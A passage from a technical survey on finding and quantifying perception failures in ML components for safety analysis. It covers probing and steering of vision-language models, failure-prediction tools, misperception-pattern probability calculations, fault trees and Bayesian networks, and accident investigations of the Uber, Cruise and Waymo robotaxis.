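Theodoridis and colleagues suggest a better vision encoder for perceptual failures, and better training in connecting images with language for cognitive ones. Their own results show that a better encoder will not always fix a perceptual failure. At short range, the vision encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL preserved enough of the image's layout for a probe to detect which way a bicycle was facing, but the language model that followed did not use this information well. In such cases, the last layer can lack information that the encoder supplied.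 Before replacing an encoder, an engineer should probe the layers one by one to find where the information disappears.

Some cognitive failures may have a fairly trivial cause. A language model spreads its probability over many tokens (words and word fragments), and several of them can express the same answer. For instance, "None" and its variants can take probability away from "zero", so that a wrong answer ranks first. A simple classifier that accounted for such near-synonyms closed most of the gap between model and probe in some cases but did not help in others. Results also depend on how the question is asked. Ovis2.5 scored 100 percent on the blinkers when the prompt listed the possible answers, and 50 percent when the researchers left the list out and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right".

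The evidence comes mostly from simulated scenes. When tested on real photographs, probes trained on these scenes were 82 to 98 percent correct about the presence of pedestrians and 62 to 90 percent correct about their number. The researchers did not test blinkers or directions on real images. A probe can also miss information that a layer holds in a more complicated form, but this matters less at the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that layer with weighted sums.

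A probe would be easier to use than the map to CLIP for the 2020 head-pose component, because the simulator recorded every head angle. The engineer could train a probe on the component's embeddings of shadowed faces to tell turned heads from straight ones, then test it on faces it had not seen. If the probe succeeded where the component fails, she would start with the decision layer.

### Whether the network uses a concept

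A network may encode a concept without using it. For instance, a head-pose component's embedding might reveal whether the driver wears glasses even if glasses don't affect the component's output. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

Theodoridis and colleagues steered the model by taking the direction $s$ that a probe had learned and adding it to the model's internal numbers $a$, giving $a+\alpha s$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then asked the model to describe the image. For every model, adding the direction for "no pedestrian" removed any mention of a pedestrian from at least 94 percent of descriptions of scenes that contained one, and the descriptions otherwise remained accurate. This was a generous test, because they counted a success if any of several strengths worked.

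In DriveFusionQA, steering changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 descriptions, although a probe could read that number with 82 percent accuracy. The model also answered 83 percent of direct questions about the number correctly, so it must have used the information. Either it relies on a different direction than the probe found, or the steering was too crude. A probe's ability to read a concept therefore does not show that the concept produces the output.

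A medical example shows the same difficulty when engineers attempt a repair. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, present a tool that describes each neuron by the images that activate it most strongly. SemanticLens crops these images to the part that mattered and averages their embeddings from CLIP or a similar model:

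$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of cropped images for neuron $k$, and $F$ is the CLIP-like model. A user can type a phrase and find the neurons whose $\vartheta_k$ is closest to it. The tool also estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given output, using a method related to the relevance propagation in HUDD.

Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of skin. Some neurons responded to signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but others responded to reddened skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", so the network might miss a melanoma because the surrounding skin is red or there is a plaster in the photograph. This is useful hazard information because a clinic can recognise and count lesions on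 reddened skin.

The researchers then tried two repairs. They switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, which they had linked to these irrelevant cues. Separately, they retrained the network after removing the affected photographs and adding artificial plasters, rulers and redness to others at random. Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on clean photographs. But when the researchers added a red tint to images without melanoma, the network with the disabled neurons still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy, while the retrained network was much less sensitive to the tint.

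The labels on the 40 neurons may well have been right, but the network evidently carried information about redness in other neurons too, so the list did not cover the whole cause. An engineer who stopped after disabling those 40 would have wrongly believed that she had removed the hazard.

### Cues that nobody listed

The map to CLIP and the probes can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. An engineer who lists "wheels", "text" and "metallic" will not discover that a network depends on the road surface. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to depend on misleading cues planted in the images. They then checked whether three kinds of explanation (heatmaps, tests for named concepts, and lists of influential training examples) would reveal the dependence to a user who did not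 know the cue.

The explanations were ineffective in this situation, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to rely on a planted cue when it did not. For safety analysis, this matters more than a low score on known cues, because a team that already suspects a cue can test it directly by changing it in the image.

SemanticLens offers a partial answer because it starts from the neurons. It matches them to the user's list and flags any neuron that fits no entry better than it fits an empty phrase. Dreyer and colleagues examined the flagged neurons that mattered for the class "ox" in a network trained on ImageNet. They found neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which often accompany oxen in the training photographs.

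They confirmed that such cues affect the output. They generated pictures that contained an Indian person, a cart and palm trees but no ox, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Single cues had much less effect, so testing them one at a time could have missed the problem.

This is encouraging, but unlike the cues in the test by Adebayo and colleagues, the palm trees were not added deliberately, so nobody knows how many other cues the inspection missed. A person also still has to look at the images for each flagged neuron and recognise what they share. That is hard when one neuron responds to several unrelated things, as Dreyer and colleagues found in VGG-16, the network that SAFE uses to group failures.

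A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures. It is a small additional network that rewrites an embedding $z$ as a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, so that each entry, called a feature, has a better chance of standing for one thing. Its training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z-z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_m |h_m|$$

where $\hat z$ is the embedding rebuilt from the list and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours zeros.

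In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) use such features to predict when CLIP and similar models will misclassify an image. Their autoencoder learns 49,152 features without anyone having to supply a list of concepts. For each image, they pass the 300 most active features to another network, which predicts whether the model's answer is correct. They train the autoencoder and the predictor together to make the features more useful for predicting failures.

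FailSAE was tested on three collections of everyday images, none from a safety-critical task. Given one image that CLIP got right and one that it got wrong, FailSAE ranked the pair correctly 94, 86 and 81 percent of the time, beating the four earlier methods in the comparison. It would still be imprecise as an alarm. With the threshold set so that it classified 95 percent of one group correctly, it misclassified 32, 56 and 65 percent of the other.

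The explanations are weaker than the predictions. The researchers inspected the 2,458 features with the highest average activity and found that 25.5 percent responded consistently to one class of object, compared with 18.6 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Of the 1,000 features most often active when CLIP was right, 703 were specific to a few classes, compared with 586 of the 1,000 most often active when it misclassified ordinary, unaltered images. More of the features in the second group responded to many classes or to an image's style.

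A drop in class-specific features explains little about a failure. For distorted pictures of sports cars, one feature that dropped out responds to two-door convertibles, and its loss mostly confirms that CLIP no longer recognised the car. The features that appear during failures could be more useful, since one of them might represent the distortion itself. But Ma and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated one such feature, which appeared in distorted pictures of triumphal arches, shared only a style. An engineer would have to describe that style in words before asking how often it will appear in camera images.

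## From a described failure to a system hazard and its probability

An engineer who knows that the head-pose component fails on turned heads in shadow still has to work out how the failure affects the rest of the car and how often it will happen when the driver needs the warning.

### When a failure matters

Many failures are harmless because of the situation where they occur. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops. The class is wrong, but stopping is still right. Other parts of the system can also make up for a failure. A radar may detect a car that the camera missed, and a tracker, a program that follows objects from one frame to the next, can keep a record of a car for a few frames after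 the detector loses it.

A brief perception failure can cause a crash if the planner reacts to it. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated test in which the driving software Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost the person for a few frames, and planned a new path as if nobody were there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could no longer avoid a collision. In other tests, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, or followed a walking pedestrian and ended up in the wrong lane. When the researchers examined the cases by hand, they often found a chain of failures rather than a single source.

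### Testing the network alone and in the car

Most methods for describing failures start from tests of the component alone, on a fixed set of images. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, checked how well such tests predict what happens when the component controls a car. They used 90 simulated scenarios and three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, that steer a car from camera images. They first showed each network the images from a scenario and accepted an average steering error below 2.5 degrees. They then let the network steer the simulated car through the same scenario and accepted a deviation from the lane centre below about one metre.

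| Result in 90 scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Acceptable alone, unacceptable in the car | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Unacceptable alone, acceptable in the car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unacceptable in both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46 to 63 percent of the scenarios, and in almost all of these the network did acceptably alone but not in the car. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car left the centre of its lane by more than 1.5 metres. Each small error moved the car slightly, so the next image came from a slightly worse position, and the errors accumulated. A large average error did reliably predict unacceptable driving. Of the 76 cases in which a network did badly alone, 74 were also unacceptable in the car.

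The size of the disagreement depends partly on the chosen limits. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5-degree limit from a car travelling at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, and a faster car would stray by a metre with a smaller error. But they report that halving the limit does not change their conclusion, and the rank correlation between the two measurements, which does not depend on a limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks. The networks also drove poorly, with unacceptable results in at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, so the disagreement might differ for a better network.

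The researchers then looked for rules that engineers could use to decide when the cheaper test is enough, such as "on straight roads with pavement alongside". No rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71 percent accuracy, and the rules differed from one network to the next. This is to be expected if, as *Mind the Gap!* (2021) says, nobody can foresee how single, possibly small, errors lead to a failure of the whole car.

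Newer evidence concerns the ranking of conditions, which matters more for hazard information. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) disturbed the inputs of two driving networks, one using a camera and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It compared the networks' errors on recorded data with their performance in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which their outputs controlled a vehicle. For the camera network, none of the five disturbances that caused the largest squared errors was among the five that caused the most driving failures. For the lidar network, the correlation between path error and failure rate was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Driving failures also clustered at particular places on the route, so the same disturbance could be harmless in one place and cause a collision in another.

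An engineer who sorts weak slices by error rate may therefore start with the wrong one. Unlike a steering network's output, the head-pose component's output does not affect what the next image shows, so its errors cannot accumulate through the images. They can still accumulate in the program that counts how long the driver has looked away.

### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) extends the ISO 21448 chain, in which a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency and the component gives a poor output. Burton adds the cause of the insufficiency, such as too few images of shadowed faces, and the processing that follows the output. He calls a wrong output an error, and calls it a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

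Engineers can therefore reduce the number of wrong outputs during design, for example by balancing the training data, or catch them during operation, for example by comparing them with another sensor's output. Burton says that later processing may filter out sporadic errors, but consecutive ones are harder to catch, and a missed object may be harder to notice than a false alarm. His sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists no operation-time measure for wrong classes. Labeling a turned head "straight" is a wrong-class error, so an engineer would have to find a countermeasure elsewhere in the car.

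Burton also states what an acceptable failure rate means. Let $P(i)$ be the probability that input $i$ occurs in use, $A(i)$ the assumptions about the conditions of use, and $G(i)$ the guarantee that the output has to meet. The system is acceptably safe if

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i)}P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)}P(i)}\ \ge\ AC$$

where $AC$ is the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the guarantee. The guarantee need not apply to single images. For the pedestrian detector, it requires a sufficiently accurate detection within any sequence of $N$ images.

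Engineers do not know $P(i)$, so in practice they count failures in a test set, which treats every input as equally likely. The resulting failure rate can differ greatly from the rate on the road. Suppose the component fails on 60 percent of shadowed, turned heads and on 1 percent of everything else. If such heads make up 10 percent of the test images, the measured failure rate is 6.9 percent. If they occur in 0.5 percent of driving time, the rate on the road is 1.3 percent. Burton accepts that nobody can describe $P(i)$ perfectly for a task like driving, so every such rate is an approximation. His model defines the quantities an engineer needs but does not include a way to measure them.

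### Patterns of misperception

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, go a step further and calculate a crash probability from a detector's error rate. The team, from the University of Waterloo and the car supplier DENSO, combines a driving scenario $S$ in which wrong behaviour by the car would cause a crash with a pattern of wrong outputs $M$ that would cause this behaviour. They call the pair a hazardous misperception pattern. The probability of a crash through one such pattern is

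$$P(\text{crash},M,S)=P(\text{crash}\mid M,S)\;P(M\mid S)\;P(S)$$

The last factor is the exposure to the scenario. Triggering conditions $T_j$, which the team calls perception-only conditions, enter through the middle factor:

$$P(M\mid S)=\sum_j P(M\mid S,T_j)\,P(T_j\mid S)$$

Slice discovery and rule learning can supply the conditions for this sum. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the conditions from CV-HAZOP and their frequencies from sources outside the project, such as weather services for rain and sales statistics for car colours.

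Their worked example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h and relies on a lidar detector that produces ten frames a second. From physics and simulation, they found that an interruption of braking for 0.48 seconds could cause a collision in the worst case. That is five frames. The tracker forgets a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss it at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames. If each miss is independent of the others and has probability $p$, the chance of this is at most

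$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

The team treated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, as the only triggering condition.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the vehicle | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
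| Chance of at least 14 misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Weighting the last row by the first gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The team assumed that there is a junction every 500 metres, that a stationary vehicle is at every junction, and that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. This gives a bound of $2.2\times10^{-7}$.

This probability applies to a single frame, so at ten frames a second it could mean a crash about every 126 hours of driving. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them, because their estimate is based on only 67 frames and has a wide margin of error. With the measured 4.5 percent instead of the upper bound, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene would be about 1 in 10 million, some 20,000 times lower. Testing a few hundred more crowded frames would probably improve this estimate more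 than using a better detector.

The assumption that misses are independent is a more serious problem, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector misses a car because of its unusual shape or shiny surface, it will probably miss it in the next frame too. Suppose one stationary vehicle in a thousand is so unusual that the detector never detects it. The pattern then occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated bound, while the share of missed frames hardly changes. Descriptions of triggering conditions help identify the cases in which failures persist.

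Misperception patterns also show how much depends on the program that receives the output. If a component has a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong on each frame, independently of the others, the chance of 14 misses in 55 frames with the tracker from the example is less than 3 in a billion. The invented driver-warning program restarts its two-second count at every "straight", so at 30 frames a second, one wrong output among 60 is enough to restart it. The chance of at least one is 87 percent.

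*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car pattern, with the same nine and five frames, in a safety argument for a monitor that runs during driving. It counts a missed car as hazardous only if that car is inside a region of interest in the image.

### Fault trees and the hazard boundary

Fault trees are an older way of combining probabilities. An analyst writes the hazard at the top and works down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. If the events are independent, the probabilities are

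$$P_{\text{AND}}=\prod_i p_i,\qquad P_{\text{OR}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

In the fault tree for the head-pose camera, the top event is an inattentive driver who gets no warning. An AND gate below it combines two inputs, an inattentive driver and a silent warning. An OR gate combines three possible causes of the silent warning: the component keeps outputting "straight", the driver has switched the warning off, or the loudspeaker is broken.

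*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses HAZOP and fault trees in the opposite direction, to break down a system's safety target into targets for its ML components. Suppose the carmaker tolerates the head-pose hazard for 0.001 percent of driving time, and drivers are inattentive for 5 percent of it. If the two events are independent, the warning may be silent for at most 0.02 percent of the time, and the component gets part of that allowance. Dong and colleagues express a component's reliability as the probability that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input. They estimate this by combining evidence of how well the component withstands small changes to its inputs with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

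A fault tree contains only the combinations of events that the analyst thought of. Sharifi and colleagues argue that fault trees and HAZOP cannot cover every way a hazard can arise, because the components interact in complex ways and ML components are opaque. They instead search for the hazard boundary, which separates safe from unsafe combinations of a driving scenario and a component's behaviour. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of scenarios and a set of component output sequences. It pairs members of the two sets, runs each pair in a driving simulator, and keeps the candidates whose pairs fall close to the boundary.

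The boundary is probabilistic because the simulator moves pedestrians at random and very similar inputs can lead to different results. In tests with a complete open-source driving system, the method found significantly more distinct regions of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm. An engineer could use the boundary regions it finds to check whether a described failure falls on the unsafe side in the scenarios where it occurs.

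The formula for an AND gate is also accurate only if the failures are independent. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a car whose perception and driving policy can both fail. The risk of an accident depended mostly on how often the policy fails when perception works. Raising the policy's failure rate for hazards that perception detects late made little difference, because both rarely fail on the same hazard with the chosen parameters. In real scenes, failures tend to coincide more often. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that a detector's errors often depend on the scene, for example on an object's position relative to the car or on other objects in a group. It trains a model to imitate these errors, then searches for plausible ones that push a planner towards a collision.

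### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from each influence to what it affects, and a table for every variable that gives its probabilities for each combination of its direct influences, called its parents. The probability of any complete situation is the product

$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(V_i\mid \text{parents of }V_i)$$

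When the car observes one of the variables, software can update the probabilities of all the others.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connect such a network to SafeML, a method that detects when an input differs from the training data. They simulate a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human driver, in which an ML component reads speed-limit signs. SafeML compares the colour values in each picture with those in the training pictures of the class the component chose. If the difference is statistically significant, it flags the reading as unreliable. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors to calculate a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

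When the speed and distance were in order and there was no mark, the network gave a probability of 42 percent for "fully safe" and 4 percent for "critical ML failure". With the mark, these probabilities were 2 and 54 percent, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious mode. Without SafeML, the system could report a safe state after misreading a sign.

The 54 percent comes from the probability tables in the network, and the experiments do not compare it with how often the component was wrong. The component had read the sign correctly in two of the eight marked examples. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on misread signs, so their results do not show how often SafeML would mark ordinary ones. It might mark them often, because one picture usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands of training pictures together.

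The mark also does not show what is unusual about a picture. An engineer who knows a triggering condition can add it to the network as a separate variable. For the head-pose camera, she could draw arrows from "head turned" to both "driver inattentive" and "component outputs 'straight'". These would show that a turned head makes the warning more necessary and less likely.

### Errors that the system can tolerate

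An engineer can also start from the rest of the system and calculate which wrong outputs would endanger it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it is heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

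The researchers divided position and heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible outputs. They first confirmed that the controller is safe if every output is correct. Then they left TaxiNet out, allowed any output at any moment, and had software trace every route to an unsafe state back to the output that made it unavoidable. The remaining output sequences form the weakest assumption, the least that any perception network has to satisfy for the system to be safe.

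The nine outputs lead to only three commands: left, right and straight on. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and heading further right, it has to turn left at once. Three outputs produce that command, and two of them are wrong but harmless. The other six lead to an unsafe state. If the aircraft is on the line and heading straight, no single wrong output is dangerous.

The calculation scales reasonably well, taking 82 seconds with 303 possible outputs. The software can also monitor TaxiNet's outputs during operation and abort when a sequence would violate the assumption. This guarantees safety if the model of the aircraft is right, but the probability of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Aborting may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway, but it is much less acceptable for a car on a motorway.

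Applying this method to the driver warning would expose the timer's weakness. If engineers changed the timer to restart only after 15 consecutive "straight" outputs, scattered errors would no longer restart it, but a shadow lasting several seconds would still silence the warning.

Păsăreanu and others later added probabilities and triggering conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones. It estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. For each lighting condition $e$, they counted how often each output $y$ occurred in each true state $s$, which gives a probability $\alpha_e(y\mid s)$. The probability that the aircraft moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step is then

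$$P_e(s,s')=\sum_{y\,:\,f(s,g(y))=s'}\alpha_e(y\mid s)$$

where $g$ is the controller's command and $f$ is the aircraft's response. Repeating this step gives the probability of straying too far from the line. The table shows the worst case over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and heading straight.

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of straying too far |
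|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. TaxiNet's heading errors are about five times as common in the dark, but the risk to the aircraft is 18 times as high. This is why an engineer should carry each triggering condition separately through to the system. The model draws a new output at every step, so it has the same weakness as the stopped-car calculation. If one patch of shadow causes the same error ten times in a row, the real risk may differ from the calculated one.

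### The head-pose hazard in figures

An engineer can now estimate the head-pose hazard. All the values in this table are illustrative.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Where a real value could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The head is turned and the eyes are in shadow | 0.5% of driving time | Recordings of ordinary drives, with head angle and light measured |
| The component then outputs "straight" | 60% | New images that meet the condition |
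| The failure lasts long enough to silence the warning | 30% | Recorded sequences passed through the warning program |
| The driver is inattentive | 5% | Observation of drivers |

Multiplying the four values gives

$$0.005\times0.60\times0.30\times0.05=0.000045$$

or about 0.16 seconds in every hour of driving. If each episode lasts three seconds, one occurs about every 18 hours.

This calculation is wrong because the 5 percent describes drivers in general. The hazard arises only when the head is turned far to the side, and drivers in that position are much more likely to be inattentive. The correct product uses conditional probabilities. With $T$ for the triggering condition, $F$ for the failure, $L$ for a failure that lasts long enough and $I$ for an inattentive driver, it is

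$$P(T,F,L,I)=P(T)\,P(F\mid T)\,P(L\mid T,F)\,P(I\mid T,F,L)$$

If 90 percent of the drivers are inattentive when the first three events coincide, the result is

$$0.005\times0.60\times0.30\times0.90=0.00081$$

This is 18 times as high, or about one episode an hour, even though no value for the component has changed. The engineer would get the lower figure by looking up inattention in a general survey, and the higher one by watching drivers whose heads are turned.

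The other factors can be linked in similar ways. A driver checking a mirror turns her head for about a second, while one talking to a passenger may keep it turned for longer, so the failures that last are mostly the dangerous ones. The 0.5 percent exposure may also be wrong if the engineer multiplied the share of time with a turned head by the share with a shadow, since a driver may turn away from low sun.

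The result is the probability of a hazard. An injury also requires another event, such as the car drifting out of its lane. Here too the events may share a cause, because low sun that shades the driver's eyes can also dazzle the camera that keeps the car in its lane. To get the total risk, the engineer repeats the calculation for every known triggering condition and adds the results. This would count overlapping conditions twice, so Salay and colleagues first split overlapping scenarios into separate ones.

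### Conditions that nobody has seen yet

The sum leaves out conditions that no test has revealed. Salay and colleagues include a residual term for crashes outside their list of patterns, but they give it no value in their example. They suggest that it could be based on a US list of situations that precede crashes, which leaves out 0.6 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. But the reported crashes mostly involved human drivers, and an ML component may fail in situations that people handle easily.

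The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, offers a way to obtain a figure from the failures themselves. If $N$ failures have been sorted into kinds and $N_1$ of the kinds occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about

$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose an engineer has 200 failures, and six kinds occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 6/200, or 3 percent. The estimate treats each failure in turn as the latest one. That failure would have been new only if no other failure was of its kind, which is true of six out of 200. If the failures came from 1,000 hours of driving, she should expect a new kind about every 170 hours.

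The estimate assumes that the failures are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. Failures recorded in summer give no information about snow, and a search algorithm that looks for failures does not find them in the proportions that occur in driving. If one strange event produces 30 failed video frames, its kind no longer counts as a single, so the engineer should count events rather than frames. The estimate is also imprecise when $N_1$ is small. With six singles, the true chance could easily be 1 or 6 percent.

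The estimate depends even more on how she sorts the failures. If clustering software merges four of the six singles into larger groups that they merely resemble, $N_1$ falls to two and the estimate to 1 percent. DBSCAN, with SAFE's settings for head pose, discards single images as noise, so counting only its clusters would give an estimate of zero. Counting every discarded image as a separate kind would probably make the estimate too high, and software that splits one cause across several clusters can also create false singles. She should therefore look at the discarded images herself and check the large clusters for failures that do not belong.

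Even a correct estimate gives only the share of failures that will be new, not how severe they will be. A cautious engineer would assume that every new failure silences the warning and use the resulting probability as the residual term.

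## What accident investigations and field audits have recovered

Some triggering conditions become known only when a system fails in use. Investigators then work backwards from a crash or a missed diagnosis, and how much they learn depends on what the system recorded and who will share the records.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was travelling at 72 km/h through Tempe, Arizona, when Elaine Herzberg began to push her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber supplied the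 software's recorded data and a playback of what the sensors had detected.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
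| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. It gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, but gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which were the only evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways. The designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

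The planner then added a further delay. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the planner held back from braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a collision was unavoidable by then, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, it did this with the alert coming 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

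A car travelling at 72 km/h needs roughly 42 metres to stop within both limits, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds without braking. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at any point in about the next three and a half seconds would have let the car stop without emergency braking.

An engineer who tested only the classifier might have recorded "labels a person pushing a bicycle as a bicycle" and considered it a minor error. Testing the tracker only on objects whose classification stayed the same would not have revealed the lost history. Engineers can recognize the hazard only when the same account describes the unstable classification, the discarded history and the delayed braking.

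Uber changed all three parts of this chain. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, included crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and had no one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew, so the result is better evidence for the diagnosis than for how the software would handle other pedestrians.

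The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment contributed. Some of the hazard information was available before the crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians during tests. They could have reported this to Uber, and the designers could have told them that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

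### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Another self-driving car lost track of a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two reports and draws lessons for safety engineers, which was not the purpose of either report.

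He found several points at which the robotaxi had useful information and did not act on it. It predicted, 4.8 seconds before it hit the woman, that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her about two seconds later, in view of the robotaxi's camera. The software then stopped tracking her, and afterward tracked her only intermittently. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, immediate braking would still have prevented the collision. The robotaxi sent its braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified object.

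The software next mistook the collision for a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that she was largely hidden from the lidar. After the car had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second, the software therefore began a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk by moving a damaged car out of traffic. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision. The car stopped only because it detected a spinning wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

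Exponent found no hardware or software fault. In the terms of ISO 21448, the car's failures were functional insufficiencies, and Koopman draws the same connection. A safety analyst could state the triggering condition as a person who disappears from tracking close to the car just before an impact. One remedy that requires no improvement to perception is to keep the car where it is after such an impact until a remote operator has looked. In this case, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

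The published evidence has limits. Cruise paid for both reports, the engineering report has redactions, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the material shows the company as favourably as possible. Cruise's first two reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging, although more than 100 people at the company knew of it by the time Cruise met with regulators. An investigator who had only those two reports would not have known to study the dragging.

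### How Waymo words a failure

Smaller failures leave a shorter public record. When a US manufacturer recalls a vehicle or its software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The form has fields for the defect, the risk, the cause, the sequence of events and the remedy. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several of these reports since 2024.

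Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) comes close to complete hazard information. A Waymo car had hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to the filing, such a collision could occur if four things were true together:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
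3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

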